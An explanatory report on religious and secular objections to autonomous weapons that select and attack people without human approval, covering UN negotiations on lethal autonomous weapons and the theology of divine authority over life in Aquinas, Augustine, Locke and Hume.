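# Religious objections to machines deciding who lives or dies

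## What does it mean for a machine to decide who lives or dies?

Engineers can build a drone that flies to a given area, searches it with cameras and other sensors, compares what it finds with a stored profile of a target, and attacks any match without a person approving the strike. The crew who launched the drone may learn whom it killed only afterwards, or never. Many churches and other religious bodies object to such weapons, as do many people with no religion. Some believers argue that authority over human life belongs to God, that people may exercise it only on his terms, and that they have no right to pass it to a machine. Other objectors, religious and secular, argue from what a machine is and what it lacks. Governments have debated these weapons at the United Nations for more than ten years.

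It is hard to establish how widely armies already use such drones. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few conflict zones but not widely deployed, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, calls them "already a reality" in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* and says that they are spreading fast. Both the activists and the Red Cross are campaigning for new rules, so neither is neutral, but they agree that the weapon exists.

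### Approval, veto or neither

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It does not have to be able to learn or be especially sophisticated, so the term covers both crude pattern-matchers and drones that run on the latest AI.

Two other arrangements can look the same to the person being targeted. In an approval system, the software finds a possible target, sends the picture to an operator and fires only if the operator agrees. In a veto system, the software flags a target and fires after a delay unless the operator forbids it. Military writers often describe the human as "in the loop" where the weapon needs approval, "on the loop" where the human has a veto, and "out of the loop" where the human has neither. If the operator does nothing, because she is asleep or the enemy has jammed her radio link, the approval system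 holds its fire but the veto system attacks, as the searching drone does. A weapon with only a veto therefore fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, though the veto may still save lives.

These grades describe how a system is designed to work, which is a poor guide to how much control anyone has in practice. An operator who has eight seconds per target and has agreed with the software forty times in a row is probably not judging the forty-first case. Researchers call the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output automation bias. For such reasons, many critics ask for meaningful human control, which requires that a person understand, direct and be able to stop a particular use of force. An operator who presses an approval button by habit can fail to meet this standard, and one with a veto, ten minutes to decide and a clear picture of the situation might come closer.

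The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets in Geneva, has had to write a definition that states with very different arsenals could accept. In its *Rolling text*, a draft from December 2025, delegates provisionally agreed to describe a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". They added that a system can still fit this description if a human operator set the parameters of the target.

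The chair of the group later explained how delegates should read the final wording. According to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, which is not an official record, the chair said they should judge a system by what it can do, not by the purpose its designers had in mind. The chair also said that if the people planning an attack have themselves picked out a group of targets, such as one particular formation, they have determined the targets. If they have named only a class of targets and the system works out which members to strike, the system is autonomous. So an officer who sends a weapon against a column of trucks that she has found and chosen, at a time she has set, is not using an autonomous weapon in this sense, but an officer who enters "military trucks in this valley" and lets the software choose which ones to strike is using one.

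Governments draw different practical lessons. At the same meeting, Turkey's delegate said that the text does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use and leaves room for autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorised beforehand. On that view, a person can exercise enough control before take-off.

### Setting the rule, applying it and carrying out the act

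The word "decide" covers at least three different things here, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

Suppose that, some weeks before a drone flight, officers and engineers set the rule for what will count as a target: a person carrying a rifle within two hundred metres of a certain road between dusk and dawn. The rule does not identify any particular person. During the flight, the software applies the rule to a person when it classifies the image of a figure beside the road as a match and marks that figure for attack. The drone carries out the act when it dives and its warhead explodes.

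Few of the objectors mean the carrying out. A cruise missile steers itself for hundreds of kilometres to a building that somebody chose, and those who condemn the strike seldom condemn it because the missile did the steering. Nor do most of them mean the setting of the rule, since people still write it. (This is less clear-cut where a system learns its profile from thousands of sample images, because no officer may then be able to state the rule in full. The December draft has a related worry in view: it would have states ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in mid-operation.)

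The objectors mean the application of the rule to a person. This report calls that the "lethal decision", the choice to kill a particular person, as distinct from the physical act that carries it out. In the case of the searching drone, the matching step settled that choice, and no human looked at the man by the road and concluded that he should die.

How much a machine "decides" is a matter of degree, and it depends on how much its rule leaves open. A defender of the weapon can reply that the officers had already decided when they chose the rule and launched the drone, and that the software only worked out what their choice implied. If the rule is so narrow that it fits a single truck at a single hour, applying it does settle almost nothing that the officers had left open. The reply is weaker when the rule is wider. The ICRC points out that users of these weapons likely "will not know who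 or what will be struck, or when and where", and it is odd to say that an officer chose the death of a man she didn't know existed. A rule can also leave out facts that matter. The man with the rifle may be a shepherd, or he may be walking towards the road to surrender, and a soldier applying the same rule could notice this and hold fire.

The same ambiguity caused a dispute in Geneva over the word "identify". An earlier version of the chair's text referred only to systems that "select and engage" a target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a bulletin from a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes the controversy over "identify" as one of the most debated issues of the week. Identifying a target can mean recognising that something matches a profile, or it can mean drawing up the profile. Under the second meaning, a weapon that used a profile written by people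 would not "identify" anything, so hardly any weapon would count as autonomous. The December draft's sentence about parameters rules out that reading.

Many autonomous weapons would target objects such as tanks, radars and incoming missiles. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning any system that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target profile represents a person, and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC's reasons mainly concern error: it finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which a weapon aimed at people would not put civilians, the wounded and the surrendering at serious risk. But a drone that hunts tanks also kills their crews, and no one has picked out those people either. Someone who believes on religious grounds that a human being must make every lethal decision therefore cannot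 simply adopt the ICRC's boundary, and has to say whether choosing a kind of vehicle is close enough to choosing the people inside it.

### The authority argument and the agency argument

According to the authority argument, authority over life and death belongs to God, and human beings may take life only where he has permitted it and on his terms. This limited permission is a commission, and its terms do not let those who hold it pass the lethal decision to a machine. A commander who sends out the searching drone therefore does something he has no right to do, even if the drone kills only people he could rightly have killed himself. Every step can be disputed. An atheist will reject the premise, and a religious pacifist may accept it but deny that God has commissioned anyone to kill. Perhaps the most awkward challenge comes from a believer who accepts both the premise and the commission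 but says that the commander passes nothing on, any more than a gunner passes his authority to a shell. The reply depends on the difference between a shell, which carries out the gunner's act against a target he knows, and a drone, which applies a rule to select its target.

According to the agency argument, deciding that a person should die takes a conscience, the judgement to see what is particular about the case, and a readiness to bear responsibility afterwards. Software has none of these, so strictly speaking the drone's software has not decided anything. Its output settles who dies, and the complaint is that a person has been killed without anyone capable of a lethal decision having made one. Governments already accept part of this. The December draft places the obligations of the laws of war on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, and adds that responsibility and accountability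 "cannot be transferred to machines". But the draft uses this point to keep commanders answerable for what their weapons do, without concluding that they must not use the weapons. The agency argument supports that conclusion only with the further premise that whoever answers for a death must also have judged the case.

People often confuse the agency argument with the authority argument, but two imaginary cases show the difference. Suppose a machine had a conscience and judgement as good as any human's, and could truly answer for what it did. The agency argument would no longer apply to it, but the authority argument still would, unless God had given the machine a commission too. Now suppose a private citizen of excellent judgement tracks down a murderer, kills him, and is willing to stand trial for it. He meets every condition of the agency argument, but in most religious traditions he still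 had no authority to kill. People who do not believe in God can also accept the agency argument, but not the authority argument in the form given here.

Deontological reasoning judges acts by duties, rights and prohibitions as well as results, while consequentialist reasoning judges them by results alone. The authority argument is deontological, because it forbids handing the decision to a machine whatever the results. The agency argument is usually deontological too, but it has a consequentialist version, based on the prediction that a machine without judgement will kill the wrong people more often than a soldier would. Tests and battlefield records could refute that prediction, but not the claim that a lethal decision calls for a conscience. The ICRC's advocacy paper raises both kinds of objection, citing greater harm to civilians and combatants and the ethical problem of "effectively delegating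 life-and-death decisions to machines".

### Where international rules stand

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the ordinary laws of war, known as international humanitarian law, apply to them as to any weapon. Efforts to add specific rules have centred on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states can add to it through separate protocols. One protocol banned blinding lasers before they were widely used. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision.

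The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and was due to end on the 20th. Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday the 21st (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’: UN puts off 'killer robot' rules*). According to a Japanese news report that draws on the final document (日本時事新聞, 2026, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*), the expert group is to draft an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its legal nature, and to report to the member states in 2028, recommending whether they should adopt it as a binding protocol. The conference president told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper.

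The compromise lies between widely differing positions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had asked for a draft protocol by 2027. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029, and Russia opposed formal negotiations throughout the week. Yet in October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, had called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The Red Cross had also pressed for binding rules, supported by Pope Leo XIV, whose 2026 encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) discusses the subject. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, maintained that the way to a binding instrument "is still open".

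A religious objector would want to know what the instrument forbids, as well as whether it binds anyone. The expert group will build the new text from elements that it adopted in September and the conference endorsed. Under these elements, states should keep these weapons under responsible human command, limit where, for how long and against what kinds of target they operate, and make sure, as far as possible, that people can switch them off. The elements do not forbid weapons that target human beings, although the Red Cross had asked states to do so. Even a binding protocol, if it contained only these elements, would apparently let an army send out a drone that picks its own human targets, as long as the army kept to those limits and to the existing laws of war.

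## What does it mean to say that authority over life and death belongs to God?

The first premise of the authority argument is that authority over life and death belongs to God. That premise does not depend on drones, so limits on where and for how long a drone may hunt for targets would not satisfy someone who accepts the argument. Jews, Christians and Muslims all find the premise in their scriptures, but they have meant several things by it, and those meanings forbid different acts. Philosophers and theologians have debated it mostly in relation to suicide, because a person who ends his own life with a clear mind has no unwilling victim. If suicide is still wrong in that case, the reason may be God's authority over life.

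### From God's power to God's right

In Deuteronomy 32:39, part of a song that Moses recites to the Israelites, God declares that there is no god beside him and that he kills and makes alive. Hannah, the mother of the prophet Samuel, prays in much the same words in 1 Samuel 2:6. Job, after losing his herds, servants and children in a single day, says that the Lord gave and the Lord has taken away (Job 1:21). In Qur'an 3:156, God warns believers not to talk like those who said their dead companions would have lived if they had stayed at home, because it is God who gives life and causes death. Muslims traditionally count "the giver of life" (al-Muhyi) and "the bringer of death" (al-Mumit) among God's names.

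By themselves, these verses describe God's power more plainly than his rights. Moses is contrasting God with idols that cannot help the people who worship them. The Qur'anic verse is a rebuke to people who think a different travel plan would have prevented a death. In Job's case, raiders killed some of his servants and a wind brought the house down on his children. Job traces all of it to God, but he does not conclude that the raiders had a right to kill. So "God alone decides who dies" may mean that nobody dies unless God lets it happen, or it may mean that nobody may kill without God's authorization, which is the claim the authority argument depends on.

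In his *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas turned a biblical verse about what God does into a rule about who may judge. In the article *Whether it is lawful to kill oneself*, he gives three reasons against suicide: it goes against natural self-love, it injures the community, and it is a sin against God, who gave the life. For the third, he quotes Deuteronomy and takes the verse to mean that "it belongs to God alone to pronounce sentence of death and life". The Catholic Church still teaches something close to this. Its official summary of doctrine, the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, opens the article *The Fifth Commandment* by stating that God alone is the Lord of life, so no one can claim a right "directly to destroy an innocent human being". The words "directly" and "innocent" leave room for exceptions.

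### Owner, judge, giver, likeness

On the ownership reading, human beings belong to God because he made them. Aquinas compares a person who takes his own life to someone who kills another man's slave and so wrongs the slave's master. The English philosopher John Locke built a political theory on the same idea in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that all people are the workmanship of one maker, and so "they are his property", made to last as long as God pleases, not as long as other people please. Locke concludes that nobody may kill himself, or kill anyone else except to do justice on an offender. When a person's own survival is not at stake, he must also do what he can to preserve the lives of others.

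Locke also wrote that every man has a property in his own person. He may have meant only that no other human owns us, which would resolve the apparent contradiction with God's ownership. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suicide*, medieval thinkers similarly held that people have the use of their bodies while God keeps dominion over them.

If God owns human life, no one may destroy it without his permission. The victim's consent makes no difference, just as a man who has borrowed a horse cannot give a friend permission to shoot it. But ownership does not explain why killing a person is worse than killing an ox, since God made the ox too. Locke had to add that people are equals who share one nature, and that God made the lower animals for people to use but did not make people for one another's use.

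Aquinas makes a second comparison in the same sentence. A person who kills himself is like someone who "usurps to himself judgment of a matter not entrusted to him". In this comparison, God has authority over human life as a court has authority over a case. Suppose that a court has condemned a man to death and a stranger shoots him on the way to the scaffold. The court has lost nothing it wanted to keep, so it would have little to complain of if its claim were like an owner's, but the stranger has plainly usurped its place. On the jurisdiction reading, no one may pass sentence on a life without the power to judge it. Aquinas allows that public authorities may hold this power over wrongdoers, but he insists that no man is judge of himself. The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) keeps the legal comparison in the glossary to its *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, which says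 that a person is neither the author nor the "supreme arbiter" of his life.

Aquinas also calls life God's gift, and Catholics now often speak of it as a trust. The Vatican's Catechism teaches in its passage on suicide that "we are stewards, not owners, of the life God has entrusted to us." Someone who receives a plain gift may sell or destroy it, as critics have stressed. The philosopher Kluge, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, remarked that "a gift we cannot reject is not a gift". A trustee holds something for a purpose that another person has set, so the trust reading forbids anyone to neglect a life or dispose of it against that purpose. This reading fits one's own life most naturally, but the Catechism extends it to other people's lives in its passage on abortion, which teaches that God has entrusted to human beings the mission of safeguarding life.

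The biblical teaching that God made humans in his own image gives another kind of reason. After the flood, God tells Noah that he will demand a reckoning for human blood, and that whoever sheds it shall have his own blood shed by man, because God made man in his own image (Genesis 9:5–6). Some readers think the last clause explains why humans may carry out the penalty, which would make this passage about authority too. Churches that cite the passage against killing usually take the clause to explain why bloodshed is so grave. *Is Human Life Always Sacred*, an essay in the Christian magazine Plough, discusses an encyclical in which the pope similarly argues that nobody may violate human life because man is a reflection of God.

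This reading protects the guilty too. In the Catechism, the Church affirms that the state has the right and duty to punish. In the next paragraph, however, it now teaches that the death penalty is inadmissible because it attacks the dignity of the person, which even a serious criminal keeps.

The ideas of ownership, jurisdiction and trust concern who may decide that someone will die. If the owner gives permission, the court issues a warrant, or the founder of the trust sends new instructions, a forbidden killing becomes permitted, though nothing about the victim has changed. The idea that humans are made in the image of God concerns the victim's worth, which is the same whether or not the killing is permitted.

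The phrase "sanctity of life" can refer to God's authority over life or to the worth of life itself. People now generally use it to mean that human life has a worth, given by God or inherent, that forbids taking it except on narrow grounds. But Keenan, a Jesuit priest who has traced the phrase through papal writings, argues that it began as a euphemism for God's dominion. In his account, life was sacred because God claimed it, as he claimed the temple and the marriage bond, and not because of anything intrinsic to life. A bishop who invokes the sanctity of life against a weapon may therefore be arguing from God's authority or from life's worth. Atheists can also argue from life's worth, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin observed.

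### Hume's objection

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that the idea that only God may end a life made no sense, even for someone who believed in God. He completed *Of Suicide* around 1755 and had it printed for a book, but he and his printer removed it when early readers took offence. Copies circulated in secret for years. In 1783, after Hume's death, it was published openly in *Essays on Suicide and the Immortality of the Soul*, with notes by an anonymous editor who described them as an antidote to poison.

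Hume barely states the view he attacks. *Do we have a duty to God not to commit suicide*, part of an Open University philosophy course, explains that on this view only God ought to take life, so people ought not to take their own. Hume wants to show that suicide need not be "criminal", by which he means morally wrong rather than illegal, according to an editor's note in the modernised *Four Essays*.

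Hume starts from the claim that God governs the world through general laws of matter and through the senses, passions and judgement that guide living creatures. Because God made both, his providence covers a house that people pull down as much as one that collapses by itself. If God ever sets his general laws aside to decide a particular event, nobody can see him do it. Human lives depend on the same laws as everything else, and a falling tower kills a man as surely as it kills any other animal.

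Every creature also alters the course of nature whenever it acts, and would die at once if it did not. People divert rivers, build houses and inoculate one another against smallpox. Since all this is innocent, anyone who makes an exception for ending a human life needs a reason. Hume rejects the suggestion that human life is too important to leave to human prudence, because a man's life is "of no greater importance to the universe than that of an oyster". Even if it were important, he adds, God has in fact left it to human prudence, since people cannot avoid making decisions that affect whether they live.

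Hume argues that if God alone may decide when a human life ends, it would be as wrong to lengthen a life as to shorten it. If I turn aside a stone that is falling on my head, I disturb the course of nature and live past the moment when, by the laws of motion, I would have died. On the view he is attacking, I have invaded God's province. Since nobody believes this about the stone, Hume thinks nobody should believe it about suicide.

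Hume has a separate argument about providence, God's government of everything that happens. Religious writers had long compared a human being to a sentry whom God has posted and who may not leave until God recalls him. The comparison goes back to Plato, and Locke too writes of a duty not to quit one's station. Hume asks how anyone knows that God posted him. He says he owes his birth to a long chain of causes, many of them other people's free choices. If God guided all those causes and nothing happens without God's consent, then Hume's death will also have God's consent, even if it is voluntary. When life has become unbearable, he may take that as his recall. He calls it "a kind of blasphemy" to imagine that any creature could invade the business of providence.

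The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three things "divine order" might mean here. It could be the causal laws of nature, but people regularly override those, apparently with God's blessing. It could be moral laws that reason discovers and that serve human happiness, but then death may sometimes serve happiness better than life. Or it could be whatever happens with God's consent, but then nothing anyone does can violate it.

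Hume did not want to excuse murder. In his final note he reads "Thou shalt not kill" as a ban on killing others, "over whose life we have no authority". But his reasoning also applies to murder, because a murderer too uses powers that God gave him, redirects a few causes, and acts within providence. Hume thinks murder is different because it harms society, and that we can tell God dislikes such harm from the remorse and blame that God has planted in us. If that is the full explanation, a special authority over life adds nothing to it, and someone who objected to the searching drone would do better to argue from the harm it does than from God's authority.

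### What God permits and what he authorises

A believer can answer the argument from providence by separating what God permits from what he authorises. An employer who watches a clerk take money from the till, and says nothing because she wants to see how far he will go, has let the theft happen but has not given him the money. In the same way, God permitted the raiders to attack Job without authorising them. If God authorised whatever he failed to prevent, he would have authorised every murder in history. Hume cannot easily reject this distinction, because he relies on it when he says that God may be displeased with people who disturb society, even though their acts also fall under providence. The distinction also helps defend the sentry comparison, since a recall is an order from the officer, and a sentry who treats his own exhaustion as that order has left his post without permission.

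If the course of events does not reveal what God has authorised, people must learn it some other way, from scripture, tradition or moral reasoning. Hume could defend suicide on scriptural grounds because he maintained that not a single text of scripture prohibits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes the absence of definitive scriptural guidance on suicide. Scripture offers much weaker support for killing other people, since Hume concedes that the commandment against killing covers it.

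Hume's example of the falling stone assumes that if God has reserved the disposal of life, he has reserved its exact length, so that lengthening a life intrudes on his authority as much as shortening it. Neither Locke nor Aquinas held this. Locke thought God wants people to preserve themselves and one another, and the Vatican teaches that they must preserve the life they have received. If a museum lends a painting to a gallery, the gallery's staff may move it away from a leaking pipe but may not burn it, and only burning it would violate the museum's rights. Similarly, on this view, a man who turns aside the stone is preserving his life as God requires.

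Hume could say that this writes the desired conclusion into the terms by assuming that God wants every life preserved, even one that holds nothing but pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an all-loving owner might let his property go in such a case. Believers also don't generally hold that life must always be prolonged. The Catechism, for example, allows doctors to stop treatment that is burdensome or out of proportion to the expected result. These points matter when a suffering person wants to die, but they have very little force when one person kills another who wants to live, which is the usual case in war.

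Hume had one more argument for treating the two directions alike. He wrote that if my life is not my own, it is wrong even to put it in danger, and nobody could admire a hero who risks everything for a friend. But a trustee may take risks for the sake of the trust. Locke makes an exception where "some nobler use than its bare preservation" calls for it, and the Vatican condemns exposing someone to mortal danger only when there is no grave reason.

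If God's authority over life and death is like a court's jurisdiction, Hume's example of turning aside a falling stone does not count against it. A doctor who keeps a defendant alive until his trial does not usurp the court's authority, and neither does a flood that drowns him, because neither passes sentence. Aquinas wrote that free will makes a person master of himself in the affairs of this life, and that only the passage out of it is reserved to God. Hume would reply that people decide such matters anyway because they have to. That is true, but being able to end a life does not give them the right to do so.

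The anonymous editor of the 1783 edition went further than Aquinas. He wrote that nature brings man into existence, and that only nature may dismiss him and it cannot delegate this authority. He added that if a man were free to kill himself, he could commission anyone else to do it, and no law could condemn the shedding of innocent blood. Neither claim is convincing as it stands. If nobody can receive authority to kill, the magistrate who hangs a murderer is also a usurper, which Aquinas denied. And a right to do something does not always include a right to appoint a deputy. In many countries, for example, a citizen may vote but may not send a neighbour to choose a candidate for her. Still, the editor saw that anyone who talks about authority over life soon has to say whether its holder can delegate it.

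### Which readings survive

God's ownership of people is the weakest explanation of this authority, though later critics raised stronger objections to it than Hume did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects their objections. Beings with free will are an odd sort of property, and a God who lacks nothing cannot be made worse off by losing them. Owners' rights also give way in emergencies. If a bomb is about to go off and I can save myself only by shutting it in the boot of my neighbour's car, I may ruin the car. If people were protected only as God's property, I could shield myself with my neighbour as readily as with his car. Most of us think he has a protection that the car lacks, which ownership cannot explain.

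The argument that God entrusts us with life is stronger when its defenders stop calling life a gift. *Returning the Gift of Life* attacks the whole family of arguments, including stewardship. It argues that a literal gift of life needs a recipient, and it is hard to say who that is. If the gift is only an analogy for a finite existence, it argues, then after a suicide there is nobody left for God to punish. The objection about punishment, at least, does not apply to someone who kills another person, because the killer still exists to answer for it.

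I think believers' strongest reading of the claim is that God has jurisdiction over life and death, meaning the right to judge, because this doesn't depend on God losing anything when someone dies or on people leaving nature undisturbed. But anyone who relies on this reading must be able to say who holds the power to judge and how God gave it to them, and the traditions disagree about that.

The belief that people are made in the image of God avoids Hume's objections about the stone and the sentry, because it doesn't claim that life and death are God's province or that he assigns each person a post. It conflicts only with Hume's claim that a human life is no more important to the universe than an oyster's. A believer has no reason to measure importance that way, and the measure looks wrong even without scripture, since, as Hume's editor observed, even the lowliest person is "not without importance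 in his own eyes". Yet someone who relies only on the image of God has a reason to object to killing, but not yet a reason to object more to killing by a machine than by a person. For that, they would have to argue that death by machine insults a person's worth in some further way.

### Poisoners, rifles and falling towers

If authority over life and death belongs to God, then a poisoner, a lynch mob and a soldier who shoots his prisoners all usurp it, even with simple weapons. People who send out a drone that searches for its targets usurp it only if they lack God's permission, and the same is true of a soldier who uses a rifle.

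The premise can even support the case for the weapon. Floods and falling towers kill people without usurping God's authority, because they judge nothing. If software judges nothing either, it can't usurp that authority. Only the commander could then be a usurper, and whether he is depends on what God has allowed him to do and whether he had to do it himself.

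## If that authority is God's, when may human beings kill?

Most Christian theologians have held that God authorizes certain people to take life. They based this view on two short biblical passages, and Augustine and Aquinas developed rules about who may kill, whom and for what purpose. Since 1995, popes have taken back much of what those rules allowed. Since the time of the early Church, other Christians have denied that God lets Christians kill at all.

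### Noah and Paul

In Genesis 9:5–6, God warns Noah that whoever sheds human blood shall have his own blood shed "by man." The penalty holds killers to account for a death they have already caused, and it has no other condition. God does not name anyone to carry it out, and the story has no judge or king, since only Noah's family is left alive. The Hebrew could even be a prediction that violent men will die violently, though interpreters have more often read it as a command. Taken alone, the command might allow a victim's brother to take revenge. Later biblical law limits such revenge. Under Numbers 35, a killer may flee to a city of refuge until he has stood trial, and no one may put him to death on the word of a single witness. Readers who find the authority of the state in Genesis have to import it from passages like Numbers 35.

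Paul does name a holder of the commission. In his letter to the Christians of Rome, he calls the ruler God's servant, who does not carry the sword for nothing and who brings God's anger on wrongdoers (Romans 13:4). The rulers of Paul's day were pagans, and the emperor was probably Nero, so the commission cannot depend on the ruler's faith or good character. A few verses earlier, Paul tells Christians not to avenge themselves but to leave room for God's anger (Romans 12:19). Many theologians have concluded from the two passages that God forbids vengeance to private people and assigns it to rulers. But Paul is urging his readers to obey the authorities and pay their taxes, and he doesn't mention war or say whether a Christian may hold the sword.

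### Augustine's sword

In *The City of God*, the fifth-century North African bishop Augustine explains how soldiers and executioners can obey the commandment "Thou shalt not kill". He argues that God, who made the law, also made exceptions to it. God may authorise killing through a general law, under which public officials put criminals to death, or through a special command to one person for a limited time. Anyone who kills himself or somebody else outside these exceptions is guilty of murder.

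Augustine treats killing as murder unless God has authorised it. A commentary from Mars Hill Audio, a Christian audio journal, takes him to mean that killing is wrong because people lack the authority to do it, not because life is sacred. Abraham is his main example of a special command. In *Reply to Faustus the Manichaean*, Augustine wrote that it would have been shocking for Abraham to sacrifice his son of his own accord, but that doing so at God's command proved him faithful. Abraham held no public office and his son had done nothing wrong, so a special command can apparently override every other condition for killing. Nobody else can check such a command, and Augustine himself was unsure whether Jephthah, a biblical commander who killed his daughter to keep a vow, was obeying God.

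In the same chapter of *The City of God*, Augustine compares someone who kills under command to a sword in the hand of its user. In the English translation, such a person is "not himself responsible for the death he deals", and the remark applies only to special commands. The Latin is *non autem ipse occidit*, "he does not himself kill", and it follows a mention of both general laws and special commands without singling out either. The Latin therefore attributes the killing itself, not only the blame for it, to the person who gave the order.

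Aquinas took the remark in the Latin sense. In *Homicide*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he argued that an act belongs to the person by whose authority someone does it. A soldier therefore kills by the ruler's authority and an executioner by the judge's. On this account, responsibility passes to whoever gave the order, so the comparison with a sword works only if a person is wielding it. If the person who gave the order had no authority from God, he is a murderer even though he never touched a weapon.

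The comparison with a sword also has an obvious weakness, because a sword cannot refuse. If soldiers and executioners were exactly like swords, no order could ever make them guilty. Aquinas saw that this would excuse the men who executed the Christian martyrs, so he held that an executioner must disobey a sentence that contains an intolerable error. If the sentence is not plainly unjust, the executioner may carry it out without sin, because he has no power to review his superior's decision, and it is then the judge who kills. Augustine took a similar view of soldiers. He held that a just man may fight under an ungodly king, and that where God's will is unclear, the king may be guilty of an unjust order while the soldier who obeys it is innocent. Modern international criminal law also does not excuse obedience to manifestly unlawful orders. A person who kills under command therefore resembles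 a sword only after he has checked that the order is not plainly wrong.

### Aquinas on criminals, attackers and enemies

Aquinas justifies execution by comparing the community to a body. A surgeon may cut off a diseased limb to save the patient, and likewise the community may kill a criminal who endangers and corrupts it. Execution must serve the common good, which also limits what the ruler may do. Aquinas cites Jesus's parable of the weeds among the wheat and concludes that the wicked should live if nobody can kill them without also killing good people. He adds that human courts should spare those who do no grave harm to others, so that they have time to repent.

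Aquinas allows only rulers to order such a death, because they are responsible for the community, as a surgeon is for a patient's body. A private person who kills a criminal takes over a task that nobody gave him. Aquinas also requires a judgement first, because a sinner, unlike a wild beast, has the same nature as a just man. A public authority therefore has to determine that he should die for the safety of all. Those who make such judgements may be mistaken. Late in *The City of God*, Augustine laments that judges cannot see into the consciences of the people before them, and that they even torture innocent witnesses to find out the truth.

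Killing in self-defence has a different justification. Aquinas points out that one act can have two effects, only one of which the person intends. A man who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life, and if the attacker dies, that death lies outside his intention. (Later philosophers developed this idea into the doctrine of double effect.) The defence is lawful as long as he uses no more force than he needs. He may not intend to kill, because Aquinas reserves intentional killing for public authority. The private defender has no commission to kill, and he needs none because he does not intend the death. A soldier fighting enemies, or an officer fighting robbers, may intend to kill for the public good, though he sins if private passion drives him.

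In *War*, another part of the *Summa*, Aquinas sets three requirements for a just war. A ruler must order it, those attacked must deserve it because of some fault, and those who fight must intend to promote good and avoid evil. He derives the ruler's authority from Romans 13:4, reasoning that someone who may use the sword against criminals at home may also use it against enemies abroad. A private person has no such authority, because he can take his grievance to a higher court. Braun (2018) explains in *Just war and the question of authority* that followers of Aquinas begin with the common good of a political community, while the "revisionist" theorists of recent decades reject that starting point and begin with individuals.

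Even a lawful ruler with a just cause wages war wrongly if he acts out of cruelty or a lust for domination. Aquinas adds that those who misuse the sword will face eternal punishment unless they repent.

War also kills people who have done nothing wrong, and it is uncertain whether the commission covers their deaths. Most theologians in the just war tradition have allowed a commander to cause civilian deaths that he foresees but does not intend. Weiss (2017) argues in *Aquinas's opposition to killing the innocent* that Augustine allowed this too but Aquinas did not. Aquinas wrote that killing the innocent is in no way permitted, and he counted some unintended deaths as homicide, including those that result from a lack of due care. The passage about the weeds and the wheat also supports Weiss. But Weiss concedes that Aquinas never applied these principles to civilians in war. This makes the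 reading uncertain, because such a ban would have severely limited any commander, and Aquinas had an obvious place to mention it. If Weiss is right, many wars that Christians have defended in Aquinas's name went beyond the commission he described.

### The conditions the texts share

The same five conditions recur in these texts, but the earlier the text, the more of them readers have to supply.

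| Text | Public office | Just cause | Judgement of guilt or threat | Right intention | Answerability to God |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis 9:5–6 | Inferred | Stated: bloodshed | Inferred | Absent | Stated: God demands a reckoning |
| Romans 13:4 | Stated | Stated: wrongdoing | Inferred | Absent | Inferred: the ruler is God's servant |
| Augustine | Stated for the general law only | Stated for the general law only | Inferred | Stated for Abraham, who acts from obedience | Inferred |
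| Aquinas, *Homicide* | Stated | Stated: danger to the community | Stated | Stated | Inferred |
| Aquinas, *War* | Stated | Stated: fault | Inferred: someone must find the fault | Stated | Stated |

Judgement is the condition that theologians most often have to infer. Paul, for example, assumes that the ruler can tell who has done wrong. The inference is safe, since a ruler must identify wrongdoers before punishing them, but it leaves open how carefully he must decide and whether he may delegate that work. Aquinas did allow clergy who also governed territory to have others carry out death sentences by their authority, though the clergy could not do so themselves.

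### The end of the death penalty

In his encyclical *Evangelium Vitae* (1995), Pope John Paul II wrote that the state may execute an offender only when it cannot otherwise defend society, and that modern prisons had made such cases very rare, if they existed at all. Because this argument depends on prisons, a country that could not hold its most dangerous criminals might still have a case for executing them.

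Pope Francis removed that possibility in 2018, when he approved the Catechism's current paragraph 2267, on the death penalty. The paragraph still mentions better systems of detention, but it rests mainly on the criminal's dignity. In *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), the Vatican's doctrinal office declared that the death penalty violates this dignity regardless of the circumstances.

This contradicts Aquinas's premise that a sinner falls away from human dignity, from which he concluded that killing a sinner could be good, as killing a beast can be. The doctrinal office distinguishes the moral dignity people can lose by acting badly from the dignity they have simply by existing, which nothing can take away. Some Catholics think the Church has gone too far. In *By Man Shall His Blood Be Shed* (2017), whose title comes from God's words to Noah, Edward Feser and Joseph Bessette argued that scripture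 and centuries of teaching prevent the Church from condemning execution as wrong in itself. The Vatican maintains that the 2018 text develops the older doctrine without contradicting it. "Inadmissible" is vague enough for both sides to keep arguing, though "regardless of the circumstances" makes execution much harder to defend.

### Is just war theory "outdated"?

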